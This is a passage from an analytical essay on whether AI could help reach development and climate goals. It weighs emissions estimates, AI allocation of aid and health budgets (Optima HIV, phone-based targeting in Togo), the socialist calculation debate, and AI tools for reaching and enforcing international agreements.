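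Evidence is thin, particularly for poor countries. More than a hundred teams, most of them from the Global South, applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants for research on AI and the UN goals. The institute now lists eight of the resulting papers. Two are about whether AI reduces deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and the others cover poverty projects, jobs in Colombia, a system for monitoring poverty, climate resilience, heat and climate education. The researchers had small grants and about ten pages each, and planned mainly to review earlier work, survey people and build statistical models. It is hard to isolate the effect of AI with these methods, since a country that can afford AI in its hospitals can usually afford more midwives too. The institute concluded that the most important projects still lack recognition and money. In its call for applications, it had also repeated a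 warning from Vinuesa and colleagues, who reviewed AI's effect on all seventeen goals in 2020, that self-interest can be expected to bias AI researchers and companies towards publishing positive results.

### Emissions that AI could avoid and cause

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 5 per cent of the energy sector's total, mainly by helping factories, buildings and vehicles waste less energy. The estimate is cautious in that it excludes scientific breakthroughs. But it assumes that companies everywhere adopt the applications, and the agency saw no momentum towards that.

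The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a well-known British review of climate costs, and his colleagues are more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent* (2025) they estimate that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 in just three areas: electricity, cars, and meat and dairy. They assume that AI raises the output of wind and solar farms and speeds up the adoption of cleaner products. Food accounts for 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes, which is more than half of the total at the upper end. Reaching that upper figure would require a great many people to switch to substitutes for meat and milk. AI might make these taste better and cost less, but nobody knows how many people would then buy them.

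These savings have to be weighed against the electricity that AI itself uses. Data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and the IEA expected them to use more than twice as much by 2030. It put their emissions at 180 million tonnes in 2024 and at 300 to 500 million in 2035. These figures include data centres that do no AI work. Stern and colleagues allow for an increase in emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

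In both studies, AI cuts more emissions than it adds, by about 1 billion tonnes a year in the IEA's and by 1.6 to 5 billion in Stern's. Even the largest of these net savings would close less than a third of the UN's 16-billion-tonne emissions gap for 2035. The extra emissions from data centres are also more certain than the savings, because companies are already building them, while the savings depend on what millions of other people and firms do.

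Efficiency can also increase consumption. If AI makes a factory cheaper to run, its owner may produce more goods, which uses up part of the saving. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think this rebound could outweigh the gains if AI brings explosive economic growth. They cite a review in which over 80 per cent of studies portrayed AI's environmental effects as positive, though most looked at single applications and ignored effects on the wider economy. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report partly funded by Google DeepMind, call AI's long-term effect on emissions contested. In the analyses they cite that find a benefit, it depends on targeted investment and supportive climate policy.

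### The objection that politics is the obstacle

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that solving climate change requires better technology. They argue that people already have the necessary knowledge and tools, and that renewables cost less than fossil fuels, but that governments and companies keep burning coal, oil and gas because of vested interests, misinformation and an economy built around profit.

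The claim that the tools already exist is too strong. Renewables are often the cheapest source of new electricity, but clean cement, steel and jet fuel still cost much more than the ordinary kinds. In 2023 the IEA calculated that about 35 per cent of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. Cheaper options also change politics, which is a good reply to the rest of the objection. A government that resists an expensive cut may welcome one that lowers bills, and a new industry employs people who vote and lobby for it.

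The history of solar power supports both sides. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Researchers contributed a great deal to this fall, but so did politics. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market for panels, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve it. Cheap panels then spread to places where no climate policy required them. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted an alternative to expensive, unreliable grid power.

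Low prices have not removed every obstacle to renewable energy. The US Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar in 2025, and the IEA reported in 2024 that at least 1,650 gigawatts of advanced-stage renewable projects were waiting for a grid connection. An AI could design a better solar panel and work out the best route for a power line within days, but a landowner could still delay the line in court. The panel would probably do more good in Pakistan, where a family can buy one without anyone's approval, than in a place where every new solar farm needs a new power line.

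A six-month course of cheap antibiotics cures most tuberculosis patients, and doctors have had such treatment for decades, but the WHO estimates that the disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024. Spending on prevention, diagnosis and treatment was $5.9 billion that year, while UN members had set a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. Tuberculosis is a large exception to Amodei's claim that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. He is more cautious about poor countries, citing corruption, weak institutions and patients who distrust treatment.

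Better science would still save many lives. The only licensed tuberculosis vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. An effective one would take a few clinic visits, whereas treatment takes six months of pills, so even a badly funded health service could reach more people with it. The candidate vaccine M72/AS01E halved the risk of disease in results published in 2019, but its large trial did not start until 2024, largely because a vaccine for poor patients was expected to make little profit. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, two charities, eventually agreed to pay about $550 million for the trial. If an AI had designed ten such vaccines in 2019, someone would still have had to pay for ten trials. More ideas without more money would bring only part of the benefit for tuberculosis, though a vaccine far better than M72 would be cheaper to test and easier to fund.

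### Emitting now in the hope of a later repair

Some technologists treat AI's future abilities as a reason to worry less about emissions today. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organised to meet them. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI. Marcus replies in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts such hopes, including Altman's talk of "fixing the climate", with recent rises of 48 per cent in Google's emissions and 29 per cent in Microsoft's. Philosophers have begun to ask what superintelligence would be good for, among them Tanya de Villiers-Botha in a chapter of *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026).

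The risk of the bet depends on what it covers. If it covers only emissions from data centres, the risk to the climate is modest. At the IEA's upper figure of 500 million tonnes a year, data centres would emit 5 billion tonnes over ten years and warm the planet by roughly 0.002°C. Ordinary benefits from AI could justify that warming, even without a superintelligence to repair the damage.

The bet is far larger if everyone treats it as a reason to stop cutting emissions. If the world kept emitting today's 58 billion tonnes a year for ten years, instead of steadily cutting that by 45 per cent over the same period, it would emit about 130 billion tonnes more and still have all its coal plants and oil boilers to replace.

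A superintelligence could in principle remove carbon dioxide from the air. At $100 a tonne, several times less than it costs with today's machines, removing 130 billion tonnes would cost $13 trillion. Better engineering could lower the price, but physics sets a minimum for the energy needed. Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from air takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours, so removing 130 billion tonnes would take some 16,000 terawatt-hours, around half of the electricity the world generates in a year. Existing machines use more than ten times the minimum. Removal could still be feasible, but it would be a vast construction project, and somebody would have to pay for it, which brings back the problem of free-riding. It also could not undo some of the damage, such as extinctions and earlier deaths in heatwaves.

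Schmidt's argument also assumes that the world has to choose between AI and lower emissions, but data centres could run on clean power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $40 billion to build and equip, mostly for chips. At $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $530 million a year. If clean power cost twice as much, the owner would pay an extra $2.6 billion over five years, or about 7 per cent of the cost of building and equipping the data centre. Companies often choose gas because they can get it sooner, so a rule requiring clean power might delay some data centres by a year or more. Schmidt would then have to show that getting the AI a year earlier is worth the additional emissions.

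## Whether an AI could allocate money better than agencies and markets

If AI helps researchers produce many more good vaccines and drugs, health ministries and donors will have more options than they can afford. An AGI allocator would divide the money among those options. How much it could help depends on how badly people divide the money now and whether it would know enough to do better.

Suppose a ministry has $100 million to split between vaccination and bed nets. Spending x million dollars on vaccination averts 100√x deaths, and spending x million dollars on bed nets averts 50√x. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since a programme tends to start with the people who are easiest to reach.

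Splitting the budget equally between vaccination and nets averts about 1,061 deaths. At that split, another million dollars would avert about 7 deaths through vaccination but only 3.5 through nets, so the ministry should move money to vaccination. It should stop when vaccination has 80% of the budget and nets have 20%, because another million would then avert about 5.6 deaths in either programme. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

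| Budget ($ million) | Vaccination | Bed nets | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,061 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,118 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 894 |
| 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1,186 |
| 90 | 72 | 18 | 1,061 |

The best split averts 57 more deaths than the equal one, but if a ministry got it backwards, the loss compared with the equal split would be nearly three times as large. An allocator that always chose one of the two lopsided splits would have to pick the right one about three times in four to match the equal split on average. A confident system with poor data could therefore do worse than a committee that divides money equally. More money can also help more than a better split, since $125 million divided equally averts more deaths than $100 million divided perfectly. In this example, perfect allocation can make up for a budget cut of at most 10 per cent.

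### Planning software for HIV and food aid

Governments already use software to help allocate money. Optima HIV combines a model of how the virus spreads through a country with estimates of what each programme costs and achieves. An algorithm then searches for the budget that comes closest to meeting the country's own targets. *How should HIV resources be allocated?* (Stuart, Grobicki and colleagues, 2018) compared the results from 23 countries. In the twelve that aimed to reduce infections by 2020, moving existing money between programmes would have prevented an average of 18 per cent of new infections. In the eight that looked ahead to 2030, the average was 25 per cent. The best budgets generally spent more on treatment and on groups at high risk, such as people who inject drugs, and less on campaigns and testing for the general population.

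The projected gains varied widely. In Argentina and Togo, no reallocation improved on the existing budget, whereas in Macedonia the best one would prevent 85 per cent of new infections. The team that made these projections includes the software's main developers. Thirteen of the studies also estimated the cost of meeting national targets, and in all but Macedonia the existing budget was too small even if allocated optimally. On average, the thirteen countries needed 76 per cent more money to meet their targets.

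When a government considered the best split politically impossible, the team could rerun the calculation with that constraint. Sudan and Belarus moved their budgets towards the recommended split, but Sudan's total budget fell from $12.3 million to $9.9 million at the same time. A later study, *Opportunities for improved HIV prevention and treatment through budget optimization in Eswatini*, estimated that a budget 10 per cent smaller but divided in the best way would have prevented slightly more infections and deaths than the existing one. With half the budget, even the best split would have led to over 170 per cent more new infections and 40 per cent more deaths between 2018 and 2022.

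An international allocator could also move money between countries, an option outside the scope of a national study. In *Global optimization of the response to HIV*, Stover and Teng estimated what 13 kinds of HIV programme achieve across 55 countries, and found that the cost of preventing an infection varies widely. Moving money to the programmes where that cost is lowest would prevent more infections, but it would also take grants away from some governments, which would have to explain the loss to their patients.

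The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses a tool called Optimus to choose foods, suppliers and transport routes together. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters et al., 2021) reported that this approach cut the cost of the agency's work in Iraq by 12 per cent while meeting 98 per cent of the nutritional targets. The mathematics behind Optimus is decades old. A more capable system might find further savings, but it would start from plans that ordinary software has already improved.

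### Finding the poor in Togo

Giving out cash efficiently depends on knowing who is poor. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, Togo's government had no register that showed this. It wanted to extend Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people through their phones, to the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government do so. They ranked the cantons by estimates of wealth based on satellite images. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, trained a machine-learning model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty, and used it to score other subscribers.

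The programme had enough money for 29 per cent of people in these cantons. The phone model missed 53 per cent of the people who were actually in the poorest 29 per cent, while the other methods available to the government missed between 59 and 78 per cent. Choosing at random would have missed about 70 per cent. A good register of households' assets and living conditions would probably have done better than the phone model. In a nationwide simulation, such a register missed 37 per cent of the poorest, compared with 50 per cent for the phone model. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes a similar test in Afghanistan, where a phone model was slightly worse than a list of household assets at identifying the poorest households.

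Many people in Togo missed out before the model was used to select recipients. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72 per cent of attempts succeeded. The researchers had phone records for only 73 per cent of registrations. If these steps were independent, which they are not, roughly one poor voter in ten would have completed them all and been selected by the model. With a perfect model, the figure would have been about one in five. Reaching the others would have required publicity, phones and easier registration.

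The model also lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing people by where they lived when it or the phone records were about 18 months old. An AGI could retrain such a model every week, but somebody would still have to pay for new surveys to train it on.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

A programme that knows little about its recipients has to pay many people who are not poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock, Niehaus and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this adds to the cost of ending poverty with cash. It uses household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, and bases payments only on facts a programme could check, such as what a house is made of. With these payments, reducing extreme poverty in these countries from 13 per cent to 1 per cent would cost $211 billion a year, compared with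 about $1.1 trillion for paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line.

If the programme knew exactly what each household consumed, the cost would fall to $52 billion. Better information, which an AI system might provide, could therefore save at most $159 billion a year in these countries. Current data sources would achieve only a little of this saving. In Togo, adding satellite images to the household survey reduced the cost by 6 per cent. Some of the remaining uncertainty would be hard for any system to remove, because families often move in and out of poverty within a year or even from one month to the next.

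The estimate for the whole world is $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of global output, based on the older poverty line of $2.15 a day. The newer line of $3.00 raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 per cent, and a similar increase worldwide would bring the total to about $500 billion. Few poor countries could pay for this themselves, since it would take an average of 16 per cent of national output in the countries studied. Official aid from rich countries came to $223 billion in 2023, so it would not have covered the lower estimate even if donors had stopped funding everything else.

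Aid then fell by a record amount in 2025, close to $50 billion. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries, sought $18 billion for its next three-year cycle and received pledges of $11.34 billion at a summit in November 2025. The WFP expected its income to fall from about $10 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, and to raise only about half of the $13 billion it needed for 2026. If every WFP operation could save as much as the one in Iraq, $6.4 billion would buy as much as $7.3 billion did before, still more than a quarter below the 2024 level.

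Voters may be less of an obstacle than these cuts suggest. In an early 2026 survey that Sahoo and colleagues reproduce, 73.5 per cent of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of national output to governments in poor countries. But respondents could say yes without paying anything, and governments that cut aid in 2025 did not lose much support over it.

### The socialist calculation debate

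Economists have debated since 1920 whether a central body could allocate resources for a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises started the dispute by arguing that a government that owned every mine and factory could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel, because nobody would buy or sell steel and it would have no market price. Without prices, planners cannot compare the cost of things as different as steel, land and an engineer's time.

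Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, he added that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that solving the equations for planning an economy was the easy part, because no board could ever collect the data to put into them. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which lorry will drive back half empty tomorrow. Some of it is tacit, so people can use it but cannot put it into words. A nurse, for example, may sense that a child is sicker than the chart suggests without being able to say how she knows. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in an article reprinted in Khaleej Times, concludes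 that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge.

Prices also help create knowledge. A family may not know how much it values a bed net until it has to choose between the net and a school uniform. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly argues that prices carry some of people's private knowledge because people act on it when they trade. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, although most have never heard of the mine.

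Hayek's argument does not clearly favour today's aid agencies over an AGI. Refugees do not pay for their rations, so the WFP cannot use prices to learn what they want, and it is already a kind of central planner. Giving cash avoids part of the problem, because the donor decides how much each family gets, but the family, which knows whether it needs seed or medicine, decides what to buy.

### Whether AI can absorb local knowledge

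*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning. Software can already learn skilled workers' habits from recordings of their work, which turns tacit knowledge into data that a head office can copy. AI can also process far more data than any head office staff could.

They set this out in a model of a head office and a number of local managers, N, each of whom runs something like a café. If the head office owns the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of each manager's extra effort by λ. A manager who owns her café has a stronger reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes, because she could earn part of that value, a share α, without the head office. If local knowledge cannot move, local ownership is always better in the model. If it can move, but the head office can handle information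 from only K cafés, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can handle 50 of them, coordination has to make effort about 2.4 times as valuable before, under the formula, central ownership is better. If AI lets the office handle all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

The evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This suggests that a head office can obtain a good deal of local knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against Mises,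 because Walmart buys and sells everything at market prices and learns what people want from what they pay for. A planner who replaced the market would lose that information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage over AI in rare cases, where it has little data to learn from, and that laws may require human decisions. They also warn that people who lose control over decisions have less reason to build up their own skills. A clinic head who must follow the centre's plan may stop noticing what the plan leaves out.

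In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralize decisions. Head offices have tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need to belong to a chain. By the same reasoning, a district hospital could forecast its own demand for drugs instead of waiting for the central government to do it. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies. He is probably right about that, and whether AI centralizes or decentralizes decisions may depend mainly on who has access to it.

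*Context Engineering*, another reply to the paper, holds that the hard part is deciding what an AI needs to know. Someone has to realise that a broken bridge matters before anyone enters it in a database. An AGI might reduce this problem by asking a million villagers open questions by telephone, which no planning board of Lange's time could do. It would learn more about bridges than about incomes, because people who know that their answers affect their payments have a reason to misreport what they earn.

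### Missing people, gaming and consent

The poorest people often leave the fewest records. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) predict that as AI takes over more decisions about credit, insurance and public spending, it will favour people whose identity and transactions it can verify. A street trader who deals only in cash might be refused a loan for lack of records. Without the loan, she would do less business and leave even fewer records, so the next system would be more likely to refuse her too.

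Lechuga López and Lara support their claim with argument rather than measurement, but figures from Togo make it plausible. In rural areas 71 per cent of men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of women did, and people without access to a phone could not receive Novissi payments. But phone records also let the government find poor farmers about whom it had known almost nothing. AI can therefore help a government reach poor people or cause it to miss them, depending on what data it uses and how people collect their money.

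A programme can also avoid the problem by paying everyone in the poorest places. Sahoo and colleagues found that in some of the poorest countries, equal payments to the whole population would cost little more than payments that vary from person to person, because most people there are poor. Across all 34 countries, targeting only by region would cost 45 per cent more than using the full household survey, but the system would be simpler and harder to cheat.

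People may change their behaviour to fit the rules, as with any measure used as a target. If a programme paid everyone who spent little on calls, people could move some of their calls to a second SIM card. Such gaming may be limited in practice. In a nationwide experiment, Indonesia's government added questions about flat-screen televisions to the survey that decides who gets help. Banerjee and colleagues (2020) found that households then reported owning fewer televisions for a while, but that television sales did not change. An AI that used hundreds of signals would be harder to game than a simple rule, but also harder to challenge, because people it rejected could not easily find out why.

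People judge a programme by more than its accuracy. In 640 Indonesian villages, Alatas and colleagues (2012) compared a statistical test based on household assets with meetings at which villagers ranked one another from richest to poorest. The meetings were somewhat worse at identifying the households that consumed least, but villagers were happier with the results, apparently because they defined poverty differently. An AGI that identified these households more accurately than either method might still produce a list that villagers considered wrong.

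Consent to the use of data is another problem. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Togo's phone companies record the sender, recipient, time and amount of each mobile money transfer, along with both people's balances. People who would share this with their own government to get an emergency payment might object to an international body holding it. If they badly need the payment, though, they are not really free to refuse.

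### Markets with a public mission

An AGI could work through markets rather than as a central planner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes "mission economies", markets in which AI agents, programs that act for a person or an organisation, trade with one another under rules designed to serve a public goal. In a malaria programme, each district's agent might receive a budget in a special currency and bid for nets, drugs and lorries. A district that had just lost a bridge would bid more for transport, without having to explain the reason to a central authority.

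A simpler version already works without AI. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food, used to decide centrally what to send to more than 200 food banks, and once sent potatoes to Idaho, which grows more of them than any other state. In 2005 it gave the food banks an artificial currency and let them bid for each truckload. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, reported that food banks with plenty of fresh vegetables could save their currency for what they lacked, such as cereal or pasta. The charity still decided how much currency each food bank got, and gave more to those that served more poor people. This is good evidence that a central body can decide how much each recipient gets and let local people choose the goods.

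Markets run by AI agents would bring dangers that a food auction does not. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users, so a rich district with a better agent could win more than its share. Agents also act faster than people can follow. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. A separate currency would help keep such a crash from spreading to the wider economy, but the agents would still be allocating real drugs and lorries, and a district could run out of medicine before anyone noticed the fault.

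The organisers would also have to decide how much currency each participant received. Feeding America could base this on the number of poor people each food bank served, because the food banks all belonged to one charity and had agreed to its rules. Governments in a joint malaria programme would have to negotiate their shares, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its need.

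## Whether an AI could help states reach and keep agreements

Governments that want to share a malaria budget, or the work of cutting emissions, can fail to reach or keep an agreement for four reasons. They may not know the facts. They may miss a deal that would suit everyone. They may doubt that the others will keep to a deal. Or they may trust the others but still gain by defecting, which is the free-riding that shrinks the treaty in the ten-country example. An AGI could probably do a lot to establish the facts and find deals, and it could help governments check on one another. It can do little about the gain from defecting unless governments also reduce that gain.

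### Facts that all sides accept

In the 1970s, governments negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea could not agree on what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed, partly because nobody knew how profitable the mining would be. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of a mining project. Delegates from rich and poor countries came to accept its results and used them to settle the fees. An AGI could do the same for a far wider range of questions. But the United States refused to sign the treaty in 1982 because it objected to other parts of the seabed rules.

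Better facts can occasionally change incentives too. In a 2012 experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups of ten people to pay into a fund to prevent a "catastrophe" that would cost them all money. When the players knew exactly how much the fund needed, most groups raised enough, because anyone who held back risked causing the catastrophe and losing money too. When they knew only a range, nearly every group fell short. An AI that located a climate tipping point precisely might therefore make free-riding much less tempting. This would help only if there is a sharp threshold, and much of the damage from warming builds up gradually. Oil exporters would also have to believe the forecast, despite having a strong motive to doubt it.

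### Deals that negotiators miss

Suppose two countries disagree about the size of a climate fund and the date for closing coal plants. One country values getting its way on the fund at 80 points and on the date at 20, and the other has the opposite priorities. Each gets 50 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 80 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Two competent diplomats would spot this trade, but nobody can check every such trade among nearly two hundred countries and hundreds of clauses. An AI could check many more. It could also help a small island state whose few delegates cannot attend every meeting at a climate summit.

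*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, recommends building and testing AI tools for deal-making now, so that they are in wide use before AI makes events move too fast for ordinary diplomacy. This is sensible, since governments are unlikely to trust an AI mediator they first use in a crisis.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit that even a perfect mediator would face. If only the seller knows what something costs him, only the buyer knows what it is worth to her, and it is uncertain whether the value exceeds the cost, no procedure that both would freely join can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A government that expects payment for protecting a forest, for example, has a reason to overstate the cost. An AI could avoid this problem by estimating the cost from satellite images and timber prices. Or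 both governments could let it read their confidential files on condition that it revealed only whether a deal was possible, though they would then have to trust whoever ran the AI.

The best-known test of AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, a system developed at Google DeepMind. Tessler and colleagues (2024) put members of the British public into small groups and asked each person to write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the draft with the best predicted rankings, collected their criticisms and revised it.

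More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to critics in the minority instead of just repeating the majority's view.

This is encouraging evidence that AI can find words that people with different views will accept, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can help with treaties. The human mediators were not professional diplomats, a preference of 56 per cent is modest, and nobody had to bear the consequences of what the group endorsed. A minister who likes the wording of a fishing treaty still has to answer to the fishermen it would affect.

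### Checking that others comply

Some governments would keep a promise if they were sure that others would too. The Toda Peace Institute's *Escaping the multipolar trap in global climate negotiations* argues that climate talks keep breaking down partly because no government can be certain others will act on a similar timescale. AI can reduce this doubt by finding methane leaks in satellite images, or by comparing a country's reported emissions with its fuel use and factory output. Emissions are easier to observe from outside than the secret training of an AGI.

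The Montreal Protocol is a good example of monitoring that worked without much help from AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the gases the treaty bans, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

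Detection does not always lead to action. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to find large methane leaks in satellite data and alerts governments and companies to them. In 2025 it reported that they had responded to 12 per cent of its alerts, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. Better detection could not have secured responses to the other 88 per cent, because those leaks had already been found. Monitoring is enough for a government that wants to cooperate and fears being the only one, but it matters to a government that gains by defecting only if someone will respond to what the monitors find.

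### What removes the gain from defecting

Suppose an AGI studied the ten countries in Barrett's model and announced, correctly, that all ten should cut emissions. Each country would still gain 9 by leaving the treaty while the others kept cutting, compared with 4.5 by staying. The announcement might even make matters worse by showing each government exactly how much it could save by leaving. Keeping all ten in the treaty would require changing the payoffs.

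Side payments are one way to do this, and an AI could calculate who should pay whom, but people might not make the payments. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2021) tested side payments in a laboratory game about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, in which a player who wanted more cooling could impose it on everyone. The others could pay that player to hold back, but payments had only a modest effect, especially with more than two players. A treaty framework that gave players fewer and simpler options did moderately better. An AI that simplified the choices might therefore help more than one that computed ideal transfers.

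Trade penalties are another option. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a tonne, and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation of 15 regions, no stable group made more than minimal emissions cuts without a penalty, but a small tariff held a large club together. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs. The tariff also slightly benefited the countries that imposed it in his model, which made the threat credible. But he assumed that trade law would be changed to forbid outsiders to retaliate, and large economies might well retaliate anyway. The European Union's border charge on carbon, which took effect in 2026, resembles part of this scheme but covers only certain goods.

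A country can also make its promise conditional on what others do. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes that each country state how much it will cut its emissions if the others cut theirs by a given amount. A simple procedure then finds the largest set of cuts that satisfies every condition. If each of the ten countries says "I will cut if all nine others do", no country can free-ride, because one refusal cancels all the cuts and leaves the refuser with nothing instead of 9.

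This works only if the nine would really abandon the deal if the tenth country stayed out. Each of them would still gain 3.5 by cutting emissions without it, so they would be tempted to drop the condition, and a shrewd government would refuse to join and wait for them to do so. Binding commitments would remove the temptation, but no court can force a state to keep a commitment after it changes its mind. Experiments with learning software in a climate simulator gave results described in the proposal as mixed and somewhat inconclusive, perhaps because the software learned poorly.

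Automatic execution could make some promises harder to break. Each country could deposit money with an outside custodian, and a program could release it if sensors showed that the country had complied. In the ten-country example, a deposit worth more than 4.5 would outweigh the gain from breaking the treaty. But a country that never signed would have no deposit to lose, and the program could not force any country to close a power station. The countries would also need to agree on whose sensors to trust.

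### Simulated climate negotiations

Researchers have tested some of these additions on software agents that learn by trial and error. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes RICE-N, a simulator in which each agent runs one region's economy and chooses how much to save, trade and cut emissions. Before acting, the agents can negotiate in pairs or form clubs that put tariffs on regions that cut emissions less. Both methods substantially slowed warming but slightly reduced production.

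Earlier work on RICE-N gives reason for caution. For a competition, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, submitted a design for a climate club whose members could not back out of their commitments. Simulated warming over a century was 2.09°C, compared with 4.43°C without negotiation. When members could defect, as real states can, warming was 3.20°C, so allowing defection undid nearly half of the improvement.

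In a companion paper, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) showed how much the simulator itself had contributed to such results. Its software blocked any action that broke an accepted deal and held each region to the most ambitious proposal it had accepted, so even agents that accepted proposals more or less at random made deep cuts. The simulator's standard method of bilateral negotiation did better after one round of training than after many. Tariffs failed as a punishment, because they did not hurt the region they targeted and lowered the score of the region that imposed them by up to 6.5 per cent. Wozny later co-authored the 2025 paper.

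*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) let agents break their promises and varied the penalty for doing so. Four identical agents, each representing a country, made decisions for every year from 2016 to 2085. Each year they offered one another deals on methane, accepted or rejected them, and then chose what to do. An agent that did less than it had promised received a fixed penalty. The table shows the range over three runs, with effort on a scale from 0 to 1.

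| Penalty for breaking a promise | Combined score, before penalties (closer to zero is better) | Peak warming (°C) | Highest average effort promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56 | not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.32 |

Without penalties, the agents did worse than if they had all made the same fixed effort, which scores −87.1. An agent that reduced its share of that equal effort improved its own score and lowered the total, as the theory of free-riding predicts. A low penalty raised the total even though agents still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments, and a medium penalty stopped the violations. With a high penalty, agents avoided ambitious promises and the total was worse in some runs, but peak warming hardly changed.

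The experiment suggests that a moderate penalty is better than none, but the programmers imposed the penalty and no agent could refuse it. Between states, someone has to do the punishing and accept the losses that come with it. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues also acknowledge that, because their agents are identical, the model omits the differences in wealth, damage and power that dominate real negotiations. They do not present their numbers as forecasts.

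### Rules that an AI designed for people

Two studies by Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind are useful because they involve human players, who behave less predictably than software. In the first, published in 2022, four people with unequal sums of money chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players to find a rule that people would vote for.

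The AI's rule paid people largely according to the share of their own money they contributed, and gave little to anyone who contributed less than about half. Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and a poor player contributes both of his 2. Payment by amount would give her five-sevenths of their combined payout, while payment by share would give him two-thirds. In the experiment, most players voted for the AI's rule over each of the standard alternatives, which included equal division and payment by amount.

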